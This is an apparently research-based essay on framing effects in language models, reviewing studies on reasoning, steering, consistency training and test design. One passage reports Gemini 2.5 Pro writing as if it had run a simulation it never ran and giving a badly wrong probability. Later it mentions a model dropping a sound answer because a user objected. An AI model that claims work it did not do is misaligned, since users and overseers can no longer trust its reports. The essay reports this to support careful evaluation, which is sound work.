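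Without reasoning, the probability the models gave to the true class by the end of a series of experiments was more than 30 percentage points below what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have given it. With reasoning, they were close to exact. In one case where the right probability for a class was 0.967, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it.

This is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can correct an answer just by writing more. But the protein problem, unlike the disease problem, has a single right answer that a known method will reach. Its prompt was also full of formulas, which gave models a cue to calculate. Someone who reads only about lives saved has no such cue to consider the description in terms of deaths.

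A harder version of the task could not be solved exactly by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, recognized that it called for simulation by random sampling. The model could not run a simulation, but it wrote as if it had, and gave a probability of 0.847 to a class whose true probability was 0.261. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it gave 0.266. The same could happen with framing. A model that writes that it has considered a problem from both sides may not have done so, so researchers have to check whether its answers change.

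### When the rule for revising is also biased

The best case for the original argument starts from the sum over reasoning texts. Both of its factors come from the same weights and take the framed prompt as input. If the word "die" makes a model less likely to count survivors, the model is also less likely to notice the match when noticing it matters most. If the model does notice, the same weights determine how it responds. The training that produced the bias also produced the rule for revising it, so the revision may contain the same bias.

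*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025), which is about harmful social bias, gives a reason to expect this. Training rewards a model for predicting human text, and the best way to predict it is to capture whatever lies behind it in people's minds, including their prejudices. Resnik gives three statements that are statistically true of nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, the second is a harmless fact, and the third is an unacceptable basis for guessing who at a party is a nurse. Resnik argues that all three are just patterns in text, and that a model trained to predict text has no basis for telling them apart.

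Resnik doubts that later training on people's ratings solves the problem, because developers limit how far it can move a model from the original. Without that limit, the model can start producing gibberish that scores well. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but still gave prejudiced responses about people who wrote in African American English. He compares removing bias to squeezing a balloon, where pressure in one place produces a bulge in another.

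A model could similarly learn framing biases from human text. That text presumably contains many choices that people made under one description or another, and a model that predicts it well will learn which choices tend to follow which words. But the same text contains arithmetic and many explanations of the disease problem, so the model also learns the means of correcting the bias.

Resnik first defines bias as the degree to which a system sticks to its prior leanings regardless of the input. A framing effect is nearly the opposite, because the system responds to a feature of the input that should make no difference. His refined definition of *harmful* bias, which concerns the use of information that a system ought to ignore, fits framing better.

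Resnik accepts that direct prompting can get a model to respond in a less biased way, or perhaps even an unbiased one. He denies that this shows anything about the underlying representations. His argument therefore supports premise 2, that the bias is in the weights, but it doesn't show that a model can't revise an answer.

People learn their habits of revision too. Parents, teachers and books teach them to subtract, to compare two statements and to care about contradicting themselves, and also pass on some of their biases. If a rule of revision could never correct a bias that came from the same source, people would often be unable to correct theirs, and the argument's contrast between people and models would fail. The human evidence suggests that revision can help even when it is subject to the same bias. Some of the Princeton students seem to have made their second answer fit whichever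 frame they read first, but many of the Cornell students changed answers that they came to see as mistakes.

Resnik rejects the reply that people are biased too. He says that society may never be free of prejudice, but developers choose how to design a model and could choose differently. People also have long experience of human bias and know roughly what to expect from it. These are good reasons to hold models to a high standard, but they don't bear on whether a biased system can correct itself.

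The parallel has limits. People see the results of their choices, and their brains keep changing while they think, so their habits of revision may well be better than a model's. But that would be a difference in how often revision succeeds, which only experiments can measure.

### Keeping a correction

Fixed weights do rule out storing the correction in the model. When the chat ends, $p(y \mid x)$ for the original prompt is the same as before the chat began. For a correction to last, someone or something has to save it in text, in the software that runs the model, or in new weights.

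The easiest way to carry a correction into later chats is to save it as text. A memory feature can store a note such as "before choosing, restate the options as both gains and losses" and add it to each new chat. In the invented example, a note that raised the rate of noticing from 30% to 90% under both wordings would cut the framing effect from 29 points to about 4. The model's weights would stay the same, but the system people use includes the note, so it would keep the correction. Filbry and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent probabilities to related forecasts in separate chats, but did so much less often within one chat. They therefore suggest that AI systems that do science carry an explicit record of the model's beliefs from one chat to the next.

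A note helps only if the software retrieves it at the right time and the model applies it. The software might not retrieve a note about a disease outbreak when a user asks about surgery. A general instruction can go into every chat, but it may not have the intended effect.

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about such instructions. Its benchmark, FRAGILE, is built from about 24,000 two-option decisions covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Each decision was rewritten in up to three ways. One version retold the story to bring out different values, another stressed the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other, and a third made one option more vivid. Each rewrite was designed to push against the model's original choice, and the study counted how often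 the model's decision flipped.

In three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the value-laden versions flipped between 36% and 47% of decisions. Plain paraphrases flipped 18% to 22%, so a large part of the effect went beyond the models' ordinary sensitivity to rewording. Vivid wording flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did. When Hwang and colleagues told the models to evaluate the options objectively, the overall flip rate rose to between 51% and 53%. Two coin tosses differ about half the time, so the instruction seems to have made the models' decisions erratic.

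Not all of these flips are clearly errors. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The researchers had another language model rate whether the facts stayed the same, and it gave high scores. But a reasonable reader could think these phrases describe different posts, and so could make different decisions about whether to remove them. "200 saved" and "400 die" much more clearly describe the same facts.

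The same paper describes VALIGN, a method that edits the model's internal calculations while it runs but doesn't change its weights. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, and passes it to the next layer. VALIGN changes the hidden state at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, in three steps.

1. A standing instruction tells the model to step back from the urgency and vividness of the description and let its core values guide it.
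2. The researchers ask the model beforehand what values it bases its decisions on, and record the hidden state that the question produces. During use, the software adds a multiple of this "value direction" to the hidden state.
3. The researchers also compare hidden states for framed and unframed versions of the same problems, and find the four directions in which time and vividness shift them most. During use, the software removes the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions.

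If $h$ is the original hidden state, $w$ the value direction, $a$ the strength of the push and $v_1, \dots, v_4$ the directions to remove, the edited state is

$$h' = (h + a w) - \sum_{i=1}^{4} \left[(h + a w) \cdot v_i\right] v_i.$$

Flip rates fell in every case, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Value-laden telling | Short or long term | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% → 12.8% | 30.2% → 13.3% | 17.4% → 13.4% |
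| Mistral-7B | 36.3% → 31.5% | 23.0% → 16.8% | 8.6% → 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% → 32.5% | 37.9% → 19.5% | 14.0% → 11.3% |

VALIGN's parts depend on one another. Without the removal step, Llama's flip rate for the short-term and long-term versions was 45.6%, worse than with no treatment. People designed VALIGN and the software imposes it on every prompt, so it isn't self-correction in the sense of the original argument. But it does show that lastingly reducing a framing effect doesn't require new weights. Ordinary users of a commercial model can't apply it because they have no access to the hidden states.

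### Changing the weights after all

Developers can also train a correction into the next version of a model. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) do this without giving the model any correct answers. They put each question to the model in 4 to 15 wordings and take the answer that more than half of the wordings produce. They then train the model to give that answer for every wording, and pull its less confident responses toward its more confident ones.

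Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 sets of language problems, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get the same answer. For a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, agreement rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and on one set it rose from 52% to 79%. Accuracy also improved on most sets, probably because the majority answer was usually better than a typical single answer. When they trained the model on one set and tested it on another with a different kind of problem, agreement still rose by 7.5 points on average, although it fell in 16 of 80 combinations.

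On three sets where the original model was weak, the majority answer was unreliable. Training raised agreement on all three but improved accuracy little or not at all.

The method would also work poorly on gain and loss frames. If a model takes the sure option under "saved" and the gamble under "die", each answer gets one vote and there is no majority. The method skips questions without a majority, so training would teach the model nothing from the cases where the frames conflict. Adding equal numbers of gain and loss wordings would not help if the model always followed the frame, because the votes would still be tied. Using more gain wordings than loss wordings would produce a majority, but it would only reflect the developers' choice of wordings. To train away this framing effect, developers would first have to decide which answer the model should give under both frames.

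Retraining can also have side effects. Resnik cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to write malicious code also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A developer who trained a model to treat all descriptions alike would want to check that it still responded to differences that matter.

Both kinds of retraining happen between versions. The debate over continual learning in 2025 and 2026 is about whether a model could do something similar for itself while in use. Byrnes, who predicted that a model could not master linear algebra from textbooks in its context, distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that a longer context or a better notepad helps with the first, but that no notepad could turn a 15-year-old into the expert she might become after 20 years in a field. Critics reply that a system that keeps recording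 and using facts is learning by any ordinary standard, whether the facts are in a database or in the weights.

Some proposals would turn what a model learns in its context into changes to its weights. A model could work something out in its context, and developers could then train it on the resulting text so that it no longer needed the context. But repeated training can make a model lose what it learned earlier. Another approach, Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, trains a second network to turn a document into a small set of weight changes at once, instead of through the usual slow training.

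A framing correction, unlike linear algebra, needs only skills that the model already has, so little of this dispute bears on whether a system can keep one. Continual learning could still make the correction more dependable, because the system would not rely on software to find the right note. But it would also preserve bad revisions. If a model dropped a sound answer only because a user objected, it would carry that mistake into every later chat.

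## Separate chats with the same context, and how to test for a correction

Suppose two people each open a new chat with the same model and paste in the "die" version of the disease problem. Both replies start from the same probabilities, but sampling can make them differ. Once they differ by one token, the two chats have different contexts, so the probabilities of later tokens can differ too. One reply might then mention the 200 survivors while the other does not.

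A setting called *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the software is choosing between only two tokens and one scores a point higher, it picks that one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

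Identical chats should therefore produce identical text at temperature 0, but on most servers they don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that sending a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and later differences split the texts further.

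The cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a reply depends very slightly on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. A similar change slowed a smaller model, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a set of requests.

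So two identical chats have the same token probabilities in theory and almost the same ones in practice. Rounding changes a word only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a long reply contains many near-ties. Researchers who test for framing effects therefore need repeated runs even at temperature 0.

They also have a reason to avoid temperature 0, which can distort the effect they want to measure. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and at temperature 1 it chooses the sure option 51% of the time under one frame and 49% under the other. At temperature 0, it will appear to reverse its choice completely. If the rates at temperature 1 are instead 95% and 55%, it will appear not to respond to the frame at all.

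### One tendency, many users

When many people estimate something independently, their errors partly cancel because some guess too high and others too low. Averaging repeated runs of one model on one prompt cancels only the random variation between runs. It doesn't remove the tendency that the prompt and the weights produce together, because that tendency is the same in every run.

Taking a majority vote can even make a framing effect larger. The invented model from "What fixed weights do and do not fix" gambled 62% of the time under the loss wording and 20% under the gain wording when it didn't notice that the two matched. If a company ran it 101 times under each wording and followed the majority, the company would gamble about 99% of the time under the loss wording and almost never under the gain wording. The framing effect would grow from 42 points to about 99.

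Framing can bias a vote among people too. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students took the gamble when they read about deaths, so a majority vote among them would have shown the same bias. But members of a crowd usually hear about a problem from different sources and in different words. A model's users also phrase their questions differently, so its errors vary somewhat. The risk of repeating the same error is greatest when one company writes one prompt and the model applies it to thousands of cases.

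Askell and Carlsmith raise a similar concern in *Claude's Constitution*. They argue that Claude should be slow to act on its own judgment, partly because it operates at scale and its errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations", where they may be harder to correct. They also warn that a model talking to so many people could make those people's views more alike. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of the company's training process. But an instruction to be cautious does not make the copies' errors independent, because every copy has the same weights.

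In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) measured how consistently models respond to wording across separate chats. They asked 82 models to vote for option A or option B in an imaginary life-or-death ballot. Voters who chose A would survive regardless, while those who chose B would die if too few others chose it. One wording stressed the individual's own survival, and the other stressed that everyone would survive if most people chose B. Each model answered each wording in 20 separate chats, with no memory and no contact with other models.

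The models chose B 4.3% of the time under the first wording and 68.8% under the second. Claude models chose A in all 210 valid answers to the first wording and B in all 200 valid answers to the second. DeepSeek's models changed much less, choosing B 25% of the time under the first wording and 35% under the second.

These figures are good evidence that a response to wording repeats, but weaker evidence that the response is a mistake. The first wording states that A is safe, while the second leaves the reader to infer it. The best vote also depends on how other people vote. Someone who reads that everyone survives if most choose B may reasonably expect other readers to choose B, which makes B safer. Wang and Zhang expected isolation to strengthen framing effects, but they had no comparison group of models that could communicate.

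### Measuring the frame apart from the noise

Researchers can separate a frame's effect from random variation by comparing two rates. *Same-frame disagreement* is how often two runs of the same prompt give different answers. *Cross-frame disagreement* is how often two runs give different answers when their prompts use different but equivalent descriptions.

Let $p$ be the share of runs that choose the sure option under "saved", and $q$ the share that choose it under "die". Two runs under "saved" disagree if the first takes the sure option and the second gambles, or the other way round, which has a probability of $2p(1-p)$. For "die" it is $2q(1-q)$. One run under each frame disagrees with probability

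$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

Subtracting the average of the two same-frame rates from the cross-frame rate leaves the part of the disagreement that is due to the frame. For a choice between two options, it simplifies to

$$(p-q)^2,$$

the square of the framing effect.

If a model had the same rates as the students in 1981, 72% and 22%, its cross-frame disagreement would be 62%. Most of that would not come from the frame, because its runs would disagree 37% of the time even with no change of frame. The frame would account for the remaining 25 points, which is the square of the 0.50 difference between the two rates.

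Because of the squaring, a framing effect of 10 points adds only one point of disagreement, so $p - q$ is easier to measure for a single two-option problem. The disagreement rates are more useful when there are many possible answers. They also help when a frame pushes some problems one way and some the other, since those effects would cancel in an average of $p - q$, and squaring prevents this by making them all positive.

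A test also needs a baseline of plain paraphrases, which Hwang and colleagues' test included, in addition to identical prompts. Changing "saved" to "die" changes the words as well as the frame, and some models react to any rewording, so the test should count only the disagreement beyond what the paraphrases cause.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A 2026 experiment used a version of these measures to study a different inconsistency, called *preference reversal*, in which the description stays the same but the question changes. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets. One bet, P, offered a high probability of a modest prize, and the other, D, offered a low probability of a larger one. People often chose P but put a higher selling price on D.

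The same thing could happen in a business that uses a model to rank sales leads. One lead has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job, and another has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job. In one chat, the model recommends calling the 80% lead first. In another, someone asks what price the business should accept for each lead, and the model gives a higher price for the 20% lead.

The experimenter gave 28 pairs of bets to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each pair, the experimenter used separate chats to ask which bet the model preferred, what it would sell P for and what it would sell D for. The experimenter also included eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better, to check whether the models could compare bets at all. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten runs of each question, the experiment took 25,920 calls.

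The inconsistency rate is calculated like cross-frame disagreement. Here $p$ is the share of runs that choose P, and $q$ is the share of price comparisons in which P gets the higher price, with ties counted as half. Suppose a model chooses P in eight runs out of ten. It prices D higher 60% of the time and P higher 30% of the time, and the prices tie in the other 10%. Then $p = 0.80$ and $q = 0.35$, and the inconsistency rate is

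$$0.80 \times 0.65 + 0.20 \times 0.35 = 0.59.$$

This calculation pairs choices and prices at random because they come from separate chats, so no choice belongs with any particular price. A different pairing could make the model look more consistent, but if P wins 80% of the choices and only 35% of the price comparisons, at least 45% of all pairs must combine a choice of P with a higher price for D. The lower bound on inconsistency is therefore $|p - q| = 0.45$.

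In the main prompt format, the results were:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose P but priced D higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose D but priced P higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Random variation would not favor one direction so strongly. The difference between the two kinds of reversal also equals the average of $p - q$, which is the counterpart of a framing effect. This difference fell from 29.4 points at the lowest setting to 20.1 at the highest, so about two-thirds of it remained.

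Total inconsistency fell by 17.7 points, but the lower bound fell by only 7.1, so most of the improvement came from steadier answers and less from closer agreement between choices and prices. The lower bound is probably somewhat too high, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a rate. Two rates that are both really 50% will differ by about 18 points on average if each is estimated from ten runs. This error shrinks as answers become steadier, so part of the fall in the lower bound may also come from steadier answers.

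The models rarely made mistakes when one bet was plainly better, so they could compare bets. They may have given more weight to the probability when choosing and to the prize when setting a price, which is a common explanation of the human pattern. They may also have learned the pattern from published accounts of it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether a model would correct its answers if it saw them together, because every answer came from a separate chat.

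### Designs that can reveal a correction

No single design tests all the achievements that "self-correction" can refer to.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One frame per chat, with many chats for each frame | The size of the framing effect | Whether the model would notice or settle a conflict |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | How much answers vary when nothing changes | Whether frames matter |
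| Both frames in one chat, in either order | Whether the answers agree, and whether the first frame determines both | Why they agree |
| One chat split into branches, with and without a reflection step | What the reflection step changes | Whether the model would reflect without being asked |
| The model's two answers side by side | Whether it settles a conflict that someone points out | Whether it would find the conflict itself |

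When both frames appear in one chat, a model can give matching answers just by copying its first one, as some of the Princeton students seem to have done. To detect copying, researchers can vary the order of the frames and compare how often the second answer is the sure option in chats that began with "saved" and in chats that began with "die". The difference between the two rates will be as large as the original framing effect if the model is only copying, and close to zero if it has found an answer that doesn't depend on the description. The first answer in each chat also serves as a one-frame test, so researchers can make both measurements from the same runs.

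A researcher can split a chat with a model into branches, which nobody can do with a person. After the model answers once, the researcher copies the whole chat and continues each copy differently. In one copy, the researcher repeats the question immediately. In another, the researcher asks the model to reflect before repeating it. Everything before the split is identical, so on average any difference in the final answers is due to the reflection step. The copy may be incomplete, however, if the company that runs the model hides part of its reasoning. The branch that only repeats the question is essential because the repetition itself can suggest to the model that its first answer was wrong.

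Even with this control, a smaller framing effect does not prove that the model has corrected its bias. Suppose a model gambles 20% of the time under the gain wording and 62% under the loss wording, and reflection makes it switch its answer in a random 30% of runs. The rates become 38% and about 55%, so the framing effect falls from 42 points to 17, but only because the model has become more erratic. Cross-frame disagreement falls from 57% to 51%, while same-frame disagreement rises from 40% to 48%. After a real correction, the answers would move closer together across frames without becoming less stable within each frame.

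The last design in the table follows the Cornell experiment, including its pairs of answers that already match. With a model, the researcher can also make up the pairs, since a new chat has no record of what the model really answered. If the model revises invented answers as readily as real ones, its revisions depend on the text in the chat and not on whether it gave those answers earlier. The researcher should also vary which answer comes first, since a model might always keep the first one.

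To test whether a saved note makes a correction last, researchers can run the one-frame test in new chats with and without the note.

### What can mislead a test

Any large model's training data probably includes the disease problem many times, along with explanations of why its two versions are equivalent. Both matching answers and answers that reproduce the human pattern may therefore be memorized. New stories and new numbers help, as does a version in which the famous answer is plainly wrong. For example, the sure option could still save 200 people, while the gamble offers a one-in-three chance of saving 150 and otherwise saves nobody. A model that chose this gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths would be repeating the pattern without taking the numbers into account.

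The form of the answer can also produce an effect that looks like framing. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models whether they approve of an action and, in another chat, whether they oppose it. A settled view should produce a yes to one question and a no to the other, but many models give the same answer to both. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million separate calls.

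A reply of "yes" combines three things that might attract a model: the word itself, its position in the list of options and the act of affirming what the question proposes. Huang separated the first two by also switching the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared. Let $d_1$ be the overall pull toward "yes" when "yes" comes first, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $d_2$ the pull when "no" comes first. Then

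$$d_1 = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 - d_2)}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2)}_{\text{word}}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $d_1$ was −0.91, an extreme bias toward answering "no". Position accounted for −0.21 of this and the word for −0.70. A researcher who used only one order and one form of the question would have learned very little about the model's moral views.

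To separate the tendency to affirm from any preference for the words "yes" and "no", Huang replaced them with labels such as A and B, and varied both their order and which label meant what. GPT-5.6-Luna, which had almost no overall bias on the yes/no questions (−0.08), then showed the strongest tendency of any model to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42). A bias toward the word "no" had probably offset this tendency in the yes/no questions. Only balancing "approve" questions against "oppose" questions would have made this model look unbiased.

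Reasoning changed these biases unevenly. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5's overall bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the most intensive reasoning setting nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. Researchers also need to record how much reasoning a model writes, because Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 96.5% of calls on the low setting.

Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. The models committed to a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply.

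The choice of problems matters as much as the form of the answer. Huang found that these biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and almost vanished where it had a firm view. He models the probability of a given choice as

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's view of the dilemma, measured separately with rating scales, $m$ is the push from the form of the question, and $s$ is small for a decisive model and large for a hesitant one. If $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2, an undecided model ($\theta = 0$) makes the choice 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. A model with the firmest possible view ($\theta = 1$) makes it 99.8% and 98.2% of the time. The push is the same size in both cases, so a test made up of easy problems could miss it. The disease problem is a good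 choice in this respect, because its two programs save the same number of people on average.

When questions have right answers, average accuracy may not show how consistently a model answers across different wordings. Suppose two models are asked every question in ten wordings, and each is right 90% of the time. The first model gets a tenth of the questions wrong in every wording and the rest right in all ten. The second makes its errors at random, so it gets only about 35% of the questions right in all ten.

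In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) scored nine open models in this stricter way. Their benchmark covers law, medicine, finance and instructions for simulated robots. In one example, a person wants to sue a chain whose local store has closed, and the model must say whether this is a question about courts. The prompt is worded in several ways, including "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other versions name a wrong category or add a misleading reason.

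| | Average accuracy | Cases right under every version |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 52% to 61% | 0% for every model |
| Multiple choice | 48% to 60% | 1% to 35% |

The zero is less striking than it looks because each case had about 63 yes/no versions on average, and the models did not score much better than chance. The benchmark pairs plain questions with negated ones, so a model that always said "yes" would score about 50%. The multiple-choice results are more informative. The best model got about a third of the cases right under every version, whereas almost no case would have come out that way if errors had fallen at random. Its errors were concentrated in particular cases, so its answers were stable on some problems and changed easily between versions on others.

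Kim and colleagues tested small and medium-sized models that had to answer without written reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about the leading systems. They also ran each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so they couldn't measure how often a model's answers differ when the framing stays the same. Finally, a misleading reason does more than redescribe the same facts.

A prompt can also give away the purpose of the test. When two versions of a problem appear one after the other, a model may infer that the researcher wants matching answers. Researchers can make this less likely by putting unrelated tasks between the versions and renaming the options. They can also include pairs that look equivalent but aren't, such as "200 saved" and "300 die" out of 600. A model that has learned to treat every such pair as equivalent will wrongly match these too. Questions about a conflict should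 also avoid hinting at an error. The Cornell students' instructions may have contained such a hint.

Finally, a large number of runs can make a small test look more conclusive than it is. With 20 runs under each frame, a single model's framing effect on one problem has to be about 30 points to stand out clearly from chance. With 400 runs, it has to be about 7 points. But more runs only improve the estimate for that same problem. Huang's main analysis used 1.35 million calls to cover 18 dilemmas, so he calculated his margins of error from the number of dilemmas, not calls.

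## Whether longer reasoning removes the effect of a frame

A model that reads only one frame can write out the other description before it answers. Thinking harder about a single frame did little to reduce the framing effect in LeBoeuf and Shafir's students, but *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, might do better.

Frames strongly affect models that answer immediately, so there is plenty of room for improvement. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four problems like the disease problem, each in a gain and a loss version, and asked for a one-letter answer. Every model chose the sure option less often in the loss version. The gap was 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, and between 41 and 69 for GPT-4o,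 GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B. When the researchers paraphrased the problems without changing the frame, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because an earlier study had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. However, that study did not test two descriptions of the same outcome.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

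In the earlier study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between pairs of gambles. The models fell into a reasoning group, which included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a conversational group, which included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other 13 were versions of the open models Qwen and Olmo 3, and they also split between the two groups. Ge and colleagues report that framing strongly affected the conversational models but not the reasoning models.

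One of their three problems offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a sure 3,500. Its "loss frame" offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500. These are different outcomes, since someone who wins 3,500 is 7,000 better off than someone who loses it. A sensible person could therefore choose differently in the two versions. The gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, so someone who always wants the best average result has to take it when the amounts are gains and avoid it when they are losses.

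The study's measure of frame consistency allows for this. If $p_{\text{gain}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the shares of runs that choose the gamble in the two versions, the score for one problem is

$$1 - \lvert\, p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\rvert.$$

| Pattern of choices | $p_{\text{gain}}$ | $p_{\text{loss}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average result: gamble for gains, accept the sure loss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
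| Typical human pattern: take the sure gain, gamble on losses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble both times | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model that perfectly reproduced the typical human pattern would therefore score as perfectly consistent. This may explain why, to the surprise of Ge and colleagues, gain and loss wording seemed to influence people less than it influenced conversational models.

The study better supports a different claim, that reasoning models calculate. Among the best-known models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the option with the best average result. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. But calculation would not settle the disease problem, because its two programs have the same average result. A model that worked this out would still have to choose between them, and the frame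 could influence its choice.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces bias. The study used 30 short stories about managers' decisions, five for each of six biases, from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Each story has a control version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the model answers on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan gave each model every version ten times per setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

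If $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average answers to the control and bias versions, and the scale has $n$ options, the bias score is

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}.$$

The benchmark sets $k$ to 1 or −1 so that a positive score always means a shift in the same direction as people's. For example, if the average answer on a 7-point scale rises from 3.2 to 4.4 and people also shift upward, the score is 1.2/6 = 0.20. With only two options, the size of the score is the difference in how often one of them is chosen. The absolute value $\lvert s \rvert$ measures how much the irrelevant change shifted the answers, regardless of direction.

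Kraishan requested up to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning, then recorded how many the models used on average:

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The requests went through a service that passes them on to many companies' models, and the reasoning limit worked differently for each company's models. Claude stayed within the limit and rarely used all of it. OpenAI's models accept only a general level of effort, and all three positive limits produced the same amount of reasoning. The limit had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and their reasoning could not be turned off, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, which answer directly. Anyone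 who looked only at the requested limits would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.1 reasoned eight times as long at the highest limit as at the lowest positive one.

Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any of the four model families. The average size of the bias was slightly larger with reasoning in each family (0.299 against 0.243 for GPT-5.1). Across all four, it was 0.031 larger with reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, which makes a substantial average benefit unlikely on problems like these. Using more tokens did not reliably help either, within the range each model used.

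The framing score was −0.336, so changing the frame moved the average answer by about a third of the scale, but in the opposite direction from the one expected in people. This happened in all seven models, with and without reasoning. Kraishan suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that training on people's ratings may have pushed the models past neutrality. He also notes that his models are newer than those in earlier tests on the benchmark, and that he used only five framing stories and averaged ten answers to each.

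The scoring could be another cause. The direction of each score depends on $k$, and for some stories on a second setting that reverses the answer scale. An error in either setting would make every model look reversed, however it behaved. The wrong value of $k$ would change only the sign of the score, while a wrongly reversed scale could also change its size. Kraishan applied both settings as the benchmark specifies, but he did not test the stories on people, which would have been a useful check.

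### What could explain the difference

The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason the two studies' results differ, because both tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. These models made nearly the same choices as an ideal calculator in one study and showed no reliable benefit from reasoning in the other.

The tasks probably matter more. A model can compute the average value of a gamble with stated amounts and probabilities, but a manager's decision about a project usually has no such number. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found a similar contrast within a single study. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 showed biases when the scenarios were in ordinary language. When Payne converted the scenarios into pure mathematics and made the models calculate, both called the options equivalent every time, whether the outcomes were gains or losses. GPT-4o is a conversational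 model, so even a model without special training in reasoning may avoid the bias when the problem leads it to calculate.

Another experiment by Ge and colleagues also fits this explanation. They showed models a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead of the odds, so the models had to estimate the average payoff. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still chose much as the ideal calculator would, but most of the open reasoning models moved far from it.

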